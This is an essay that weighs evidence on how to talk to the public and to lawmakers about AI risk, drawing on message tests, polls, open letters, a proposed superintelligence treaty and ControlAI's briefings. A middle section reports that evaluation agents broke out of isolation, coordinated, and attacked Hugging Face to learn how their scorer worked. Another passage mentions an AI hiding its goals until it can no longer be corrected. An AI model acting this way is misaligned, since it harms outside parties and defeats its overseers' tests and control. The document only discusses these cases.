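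MaxDiff compares messages only with each other. In a hypothetical example, we know how many more people per hundred in each of two towns would sign a petition after hearing each of four messages than after hearing nothing.

| Message | Extra signatures in Ashby | Extra signatures in Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 | +2 |
| Children | +10 | 0 |
| Weapons | +8 | −2 |
| Extinction | +6 | −4 |

The messages rank in the same order in both towns, with the same gaps between them. If people pick whichever messages move them more, a MaxDiff survey will give the same scores in Ashby as in Barton. The campaigner therefore can't tell from the scores that the extinction message is worth using in Ashby, where it gains six signatures, and that she would do better not to campaign in Barton, where it loses four.

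A low score therefore means only that people liked the other messages on the list better, not that the message put them off. If the researchers had replaced the jobs messages with three dull ones, the extinction messages would have scored higher without being any more persuasive.

Respondents were also judging which messages were compelling, and people don't always know what persuades them. In AI Impacts' poll, respondents rated a dummy argument about AI and music among the most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. Even the most compelling message can fail to prompt political action. Although jobs came first, members of Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups rarely connected their worries about work with politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

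### Extinction headlines, with a control group

Testing whether extinction messages, the lowest-ranked theme, change minds requires comparing people who received one with people who didn't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments from 2024 that made this comparison. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

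In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between groups would come from the subject, not the writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

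The extinction headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this could be due to chance. So the subject that came last in the MaxDiff ranking did change beliefs when people read about it, though these ratings don't measure whether it would have changed what they did.

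Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits that complaint. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, enough that a few would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was a negligible 0.11 points higher.

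Even people who had just read about extinction thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. This helps explain Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, since a message about jobs confirms what most listeners already believe. It is also a reason not to rely on that ranking alone, because a message people already agree with may change few minds. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Most people therefore don't need persuading that AI threatens jobs, though a campaigner may still persuade them to do something about it.

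The article doesn't discuss the reverse effect, whether headlines about present harms make people more or less worried about extinction. Anyone who plans to talk about jobs first and loss of control later would want to know that.

### What would worried workers ask for?

People who are worried about losing their jobs may want retraining, unemployment pay or a tax on companies that replace staff with AI. A government could grant all of these and still leave developers free to build an AI system that nobody can control. This is a serious objection to Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy, because they care about that danger too.

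They reply that politicians act on problems that voters rank highly, and AI ranks low. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as part of other problems. If several groups with different complaints all demand action, politicians may pass laws that go further than any one complaint. They compare this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually became a single cause, the environment.

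For example, a law passed in response to teenage suicides linked to chatbots could require companies to test systems before release, let independent auditors in, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. A regulator with these powers could later apply them to more dangerous systems.

This is a reasonable argument about children, but they give no such example for jobs, which did better in their test, and it is hard to think of one. An inspector who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm could also check whether it deceives its developers, which takes many of the same skills, but an official who runs a retraining scheme couldn't. A campaigner who accepts the argument might therefore do better with the message about children, even though it came second.

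Trippenbach and colleagues admit that companies might dismiss the whole thing as a moral panic, and that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving anyone the power to inspect an AI company. They think campaigners can prevent this second outcome by presenting each harm as a sign that AI needs broader rules. Campaigners who do this eventually have to bring up the larger danger with an audience that came to hear about something else.

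They suggest starting with two groups, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians and which together include an estimated 51 million people in the five countries. The urbanites use AI a lot, fear for their white-collar jobs and often protest. The guardians are older, better off and more worried about society than about themselves. But the researchers picked these groups out of twenty partly because they were already concerned or politically active, and don't report how either group responded to the 18 messages. The groups' readiness to act is a reason to try them first, but it doesn't show that a message about jobs would move them.

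### Executives and a burglary

In the summer of 2026 campaigners got a new kind of example. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. It also reported that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

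The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like.

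The scripts started with problems people already knew about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe and ended with rules that would help. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The familiar problems hadn't made catastrophe believable by themselves, although Engagious had expected them to. This is limited but direct evidence that people who worry about jobs won't necessarily start to worry about loss of control on their own.

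In August, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Future catastrophes had sounded like speculation in July, but Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable effect and that listeners on both sides now found them plausible.

The groups then brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, episodes of *Star Trek*, and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which a comet brings lorries to life. skluug had predicted that listeners would notice the resemblance to films by themselves, but this isn't a clean test because the August script had already said that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. The discussions do suggest that a speaker can acknowledge the resemblance without losing the audience. It would have been useful to compare this script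 with one that denied the resemblance.

Engagious also found that a message about people's own lives can fail. Listeners rejected the claim that AI is making people dumber, because those who used AI didn't think it was doing that to them. They readily believed it of children, however. The script did much better when it said instead that AI is dehumanising. Trippenbach and colleagues say that people engage with what touches their own lives, but they may not if the message insults them.

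These findings come from comparing two rounds of focus groups, with no control group. Between the rounds, Engagious changed the reason for worrying, added the remark about Hollywood and replaced the complaint about stupidity. Three weeks of AI news also went by. Any of these could have made the August groups more receptive, or the people in them may have been more worried to begin with. Members of a focus group also hear each other, so one person's alarm can spread to the rest. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, the scores or the client's name, and the firm is reporting the success of its own rewrite. The firm also tested a script in favour of AI and found its arguments weak, but a company with money at stake would presumably have hired someone to write better ones.

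The finding is still plausible, because Roniger's frightening article also seemed to lose some of its effect when readers doubted it. People have less reason to doubt a real event, and anyone who looks it up can confirm that it happened, which they can't do with the Air Force's story about a drone killing its operator.

But the attack doesn't show that AI could defeat humanity, though a frightened listener may think it does. It illustrates the coffee robot's reasoning well, since the agents broke into a company because doing so helped them complete a test. OpenAI did contain them, however, and someone who heard the whole story could reasonably conclude that companies just need better security.

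### Who believes a chief executive?

When AI executives warn that their product might be powerful enough to end the world, the warning can also work as an advertisement for how powerful it is. That can weaken a warning that should otherwise be credible, since people rarely warn others about their own products.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took this for a blunder or marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A Quinnipiac University poll that month found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

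Distrust alone doesn't explain Engagious's July result, because the liberals in the groups were at least partly convinced by the same three men. Distrust may not even stop a warning from working, since a listener who thinks Altman is a liar can still reason that the danger must be bad if even he admits it. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. In it, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, against 13% who thought it would be bad. These results could fit whether or not the companies' warnings worked, since many of the 55% may have wanted a slowdown before any executive suggested it.

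An employee who resigns is harder to accuse of advertising. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just quit and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon left before his equity in the company had vested, according to NDTV (September 2026), so the warning probably cost him money. Axios reports that his post drew over 110 million views on X. This counts against the claim that extinction messages can't hold the public's attention, although one person can account for several views, and most viewers probably did nothing afterwards. An experiment could measure how much the speaker matters by giving different groups the same warning, attributed to Coxon, to Amodei or to a university professor.

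### Did the public change its mind?

Before the attack on Hugging Face, pollsters at the magazine The Argument discussed what might make voters care more about AI, and one of them worried that it would take a crisis. They had noticed that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but did not oppose it in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has gone furthest. That would make sense if people support strict measures once a danger becomes real to them.

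Several polls have each repeated a question over time. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). Reuters/Ipsos has been asking since March whether AI is bad for society. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026.

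| Opinion | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (The Straits Times) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| I'm concerned that AI will end humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| I'm concerned that AI will end humanity: conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

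Only the Quinnipiac figures come from shortly before and after the attack, and they hardly differ. The large rise in that series happened in the year before the attack. But the question is about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of rogue AI without expecting it to affect their own day-to-day life.

The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since March, but the rise since August is within the margin of error. The August poll was also taken after the attack, so the rise doesn't measure the attack's effect.

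YouGov asked the right question, but the answers are three years apart. Liberals became far more worried in that time and conservatives didn't, which is hard to reconcile with the attack having convinced both. Conservatives might have become less worried until the summer and then more worried again. Or the attack might convince conservatives who hear a careful account of it, as those in the August focus groups did, while most never hear one. In that case, campaigners still need to reach most of their audience.

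Other polls also find a gap between the parties. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, which may have influenced some Republicans. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Politico poll of six countries found wariness across the political spectrum, especially in Europe and Canada, but larger differences between parties in the United States.

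Even a clear rise in September wouldn't have shown much about the attack's effect, because by then people had also heard about Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei's call to slow down. Those were warnings about extinction, so the rise could equally have come from the kind of message that Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to drop.

A poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, which The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported in October, gives a better idea of what people now believe. It found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, with majorities in both parties, and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. (The same poll found that 57% thought AI was bad for society. Reuters/Ipsos had got 39% a few weeks earlier, but half of its respondents were unsure or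 didn't answer, so this isn't a sudden jump.)

The attack on Hugging Face was a case of AI hacking into secure systems, but without an earlier figure we can't tell whether it made people more worried about that. The poll does show that many people accept that AI could do what it did in July without believing that it could go on to kill everyone. In September, Quinnipiac found that Americans were still more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting by themselves (33%). CBS News also found more concern about humans that month.

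None of these polls repeated the question of where voters rank AI among their concerns, which matters most for The Argument's theory. In June, before the attack, 6% put it in their top two. Repeating the question now would cost very little compared with the campaigns that depend on the answer.

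## Should communicators lead with a call for regulation?

People who hear that AI could take their jobs or kill them will probably ask what they should do about it. Some campaigners answer that question first, by calling for licensing, a pause or a ban, and explain only as much of the danger as they need to justify the demand. Critics of this approach, some of whom want the same laws, expect that people who don't understand the danger will support the wrong rules, or abandon the right ones when they learn about the drawbacks.

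### The case for asking first

People can support a rule without following the technical argument for it, as airline passengers do with aircraft inspections. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the comparison García Martínez makes when she briefs British politicians for the campaign group ControlAI. She says that engineers have to show a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it, and companies have to test a drug before they sell it, and she asks why AI should be different. A politician who disagrees has to argue that the rules for bridges and drugs are too strict, or that AI isn't like bridges and drugs.

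A call for regulation also gives frightened people something to hope for. In Roniger's experiment, people who believed regulation would work tended to support it more. García Martínez met politicians who doubted it would work. They said that if governments couldn't keep videos of suicides off the internet, they had no chance of controlling something as powerful as AI. She replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so politicians should act now.

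Politicians need a request more than most people do, because they can easily agree with a warning and then do nothing. García Martínez found that they were too polite ever to tell her she had wasted their time, so she learned little from their compliments and much more from whether they would sign something.

### The case for explaining first

One of the best arguments on the other side also comes from ControlAI. Andrea (2026), reporting the group's results for the previous year, says that countries won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence without "genuine understanding and conviction". A voter who supports a ban because it sounds sensible may change her mind when she hears that it would hurt her pension fund.

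People whose support for regulation is shallow can also back the wrong rule. ControlAI refuses to back moratoriums on AI data centres in the United States because they don't deal with the risk of extinction. But someone who knows only that AI is dangerous has no reason to prefer a ban on superintelligence to a ban on a data centre near her home, and she may prefer the second if the data centre is noisy.

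Calling for a ban can also sound extreme. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises a letter for talking about "pacing" AI development, rather than a pause, slowdown or shutdown as earlier campaigns did. He is very worried about extinction himself, but he thinks milder words allow more people to sign.

A specific demand gives political parties something to disagree about. In the Politico poll, left and right disagreed more about a pause than about the danger. Campaigners who rely on one party can also lose many of their supporters in one election. The Conservative Environment Network, which recruits British Conservative MPs, fell from more than 130 members to 49 when the party lost the 2024 election.

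### Four requests in three years

The best-known open letters about AI risk have combined demands and explanations in different ways. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies wouldn't. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* summarises the letter's argument that systems that rival human intelligence could threaten society, and that the companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build them. The letter called for a verifiable pause but didn't suggest how to verify it.

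This demand was fairly precise, but it still needed explaining. By the end of the month, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) was clarifying that the letter didn't call for a ban on all AI research or on products already for sale.

The May 2023 extinction statement is a single sentence that gives no reasons and names no policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, its purpose was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Naming no policy presumably helped it attract signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, whose companies any serious policy would have restricted.

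In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute asked for much more, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A short introduction on the *Statement on Superintelligence* website lists fears from unemployment to extinction but doesn't explain how any of them would come about. One copy of the site shows 71,390 signatures. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, which should make the demand harder to dismiss as one party's idea.

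But the signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell says in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, in an article republished by Asia Times, describes the same sentence as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell's description is more reassuring, but if nobody ever meets the conditions, the requirement would have the same effect as a ban.

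*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of the leading AI companies, came out on 28 July 2026 and had 1,171 signatures by the next day. It explains more than the two previous statements, arguing that companies may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this work. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't mention extinction.

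Mowshowitz thinks both omissions were deliberate and wise, because they let people sign who doubt that it is time to act or see the danger differently. But the omissions didn't prevent misunderstanding. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's readers that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. Campaigners who word a request moderately can still expect some journalists to report it as a stronger one.

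Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the 2023 extinction statement and the 2026 letter, the two of the four that asked for the least. None of them explains why an AI system might resist the people who built it, so a reader could support all four without having heard of the alignment problem.

### What a full ban contains

A one-sentence call for a prohibition leaves out nearly everything a government would have to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, describes those steps. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

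The agreement would ban training a new system with more than 10²⁴ calculations (a trillion trillion), and developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

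To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, including those companies have already bought, and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then unspecified measures to disrupt their work.

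The agreement would also ban some research, which is probably the hardest part to defend in public. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² calculations to build what takes 10²⁴ today, without being monitored. So governments would have to stop people from discovering better methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check that those people weren't doing it.

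They admit that the world would lose some useful technology, America would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. But they argue that the present course is worse on this last point, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

A voter who supports a ban on superintelligence hasn't necessarily agreed to any of this, and may never have thought about inspectors in data centres or a list of forbidden research topics. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Until it does, they suggest starting with easier steps, such as measures to build confidence between countries. They expect the will to appear if people, including world leaders, come to understand the risks, so the most demanding proposal in this debate depends on somebody explaining those risks.

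### Forty-five minutes with a politician

ControlAI's briefings combine the call for regulation with an explanation. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She got most of these meetings by writing to politicians she didn't know and following up. At least four in five were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually because they had used something like ChatGPT for simple tasks.

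She doesn't begin by saying that AI could kill everyone, because the politician would ask how and she lacks the authority to convince him. She shows him the 2023 statement and lets him read the names. Once he wonders why the people building AI would sign such a thing, she explains that developers grow these systems instead of writing them line by line, and so don't really understand them. She tries to keep the points short enough for him to repeat to his constituents. She also looks for the unspoken belief behind an objection. One politician was sure that if a company's AI became too dangerous, the board would stop it. (She suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly.)

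The British statement that ControlAI asks people to sign has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called extinction from AI a priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. The second says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. The third asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Although the statement is blunt about the danger, its request is mild because the government had already promised the regulation. ControlAI's American campaign demands a global prohibition. Its web page reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, but doesn't give the number of supporters.

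About one in three of the politicians García Martínez met had signed by May 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts over 200 parliamentarians briefed and more than 110 British supporters. These two figures can't be used to calculate the share of briefed politicians who signed, because the 200 apparently include politicians in Canada and Germany, and some of the 110 were never briefed.

### Did the briefings persuade them?

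An assessment by lgonza and a co-author gives a more careful figure: about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI supplied the data, though the figure is sometimes treated as an outside estimate. Both authors disclose as a conflict of interest that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded.

The more serious problem is that politicians chose whether to accept a meeting. Suppose a campaign writes to 1,000 politicians, 100 agree to meet and 50 of those sign. We can't conclude that half of the other 900 would sign if they met the campaign, because they have already shown less interest. We also don't know how many of the 50 needed the meeting. If 30 of them would have signed after receiving the statement by email, the meetings gained only 20 signatures, but the success rate would still be 50%.

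Some politicians evidently didn't need a briefing to sign. ControlAI had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, after a little over 160 meetings. If each meeting was with one politician who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% success rate would give about 78 signatures, so roughly 45 people must have signed without a briefing or before it began. This supports the view that politicians will back a rule without hearing the argument, though it also means that not all the signatures can be credited to the briefings. Emails from the public explain only a few of the others. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

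We also can't tell why the success rate rose from a third to about half. García Martínez's team may have improved its pitch, but AI was also in the news more, and joining a list is less risky for a politician when a hundred colleagues are already on it.

ControlAI could answer most of these questions by choosing at random which of the remaining politicians to invite to a briefing, and sending the others only the statement. It would then need to compare everyone in the two groups, including those who ignored the invitation. The campaign almost certainly had some effect, though, because lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a public statement on extinction from AI before the campaign began.

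lgonza also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. The closest rival was the People's Pledge, which in 2011 recruited 87 supporters of a referendum on membership of the European Union in 12 months. But those 87 were all MPs. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the 93 from Westminster are split almost equally between MPs and members of the House of Lords. That makes about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. ControlAI did have a much less familiar cause, and about three people working on it.

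### Asking for regulation, or for a rule

Nearly everyone supports regulating AI when the question is vague. *Understanding support for AI regulation* uses a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, about 90% of whom wanted legal requirements for AI. People's opinion of the European Union's planned AI law accounted for 33% of the variation in their answers, compared with 13% for voting intention and 12% for whether they had recently come across AI in the media. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable accounted for less than 1%.

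Fear was still related to how strict a law people wanted. Among people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the European law wasn't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But almost everybody wanted some legal requirements, including 73% of those who thought the European law was too strict. If these correlations reflect causes, a campaigner who wants any law at all can ask for one without explaining the risk, while one who wants a strict law probably has to convince people that AI could become uncontrollable.

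The survey also shows that people readily judge a rule they know little about. About 77% hadn't heard of the European law, but only 8% said they didn't know whether it was appropriate, presumably because the interviewer had just described it. The results also give some support to the worry about partisanship, since voting intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements among people who saw AI as a risk, though not among those who saw it as an opportunity.

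Polls that name a measure get more varied answers:

| Measure | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove a system is safe before release (Britain) | 87% | García Martínez |
| A British AI regulator | 79% | García Martínez |
| Robust regulation (United States) | 73% | Hardin |
| No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe (United States) | 64% | Hardin |
| A pause in AI development (United States) | 48% | Politico poll |

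YouGov ran the British poll with ControlAI, and the Future of Life Institute published the poll behind the third and fourth rows, so campaigners helped produce most of these figures. Only answers from the same poll are directly comparable. In Britain, the specific requirement got more support than the general idea of a regulator, while in the United States the specific prohibition got less support than "robust regulation". So naming a specific measure doesn't by itself reduce support. People seem to like measures that resemble what they already expect of drug companies, and to hesitate when a measure prohibits something.

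None of these questions mentioned any drawbacks of regulation, and support would probably fall if they did. Campaigners also overstate the results. Only 5% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported the present unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that counts everyone who didn't choose the first answer as opposing a race.

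### After the signatures

In Britain, signing has led to parliamentary activity but not a law. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a threat of large-scale loss of life. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. The Commons hadn't considered it by early May.

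The amendment is much more specific than the statement its supporters had signed, which suggests that a mild request can lead to a stronger one. But it would do little about an AI system that hides its goals until nobody can correct it, like the one in the earlier examples, because a minister has to notice an emergency before acting and may notice it too late.

ControlAI has won far less support among MPs than the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a British climate law. The Big Ask collected signatures from 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI had signed up about 7% of MPs after 16 months. It also mostly meets politicians who aren't ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with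 ControlAI.

In Canada, ControlAI's briefings led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where its staff and people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified. Hearings don't commit a government to anything, but unlike a signature, they put an explanation on the official record.

The companies whose employees had signed the July letter were the first to reply to it. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government, Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement, and Meta declined to comment. The letter reached Washington days before a deadline under an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed in June. Its request is modest enough that Trump wouldn't have to believe the warnings about AI to grant it. His government could pay for research on how to monitor chips and never slow anything down. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company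 Safe Superintelligence, supported the letter but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse," according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.
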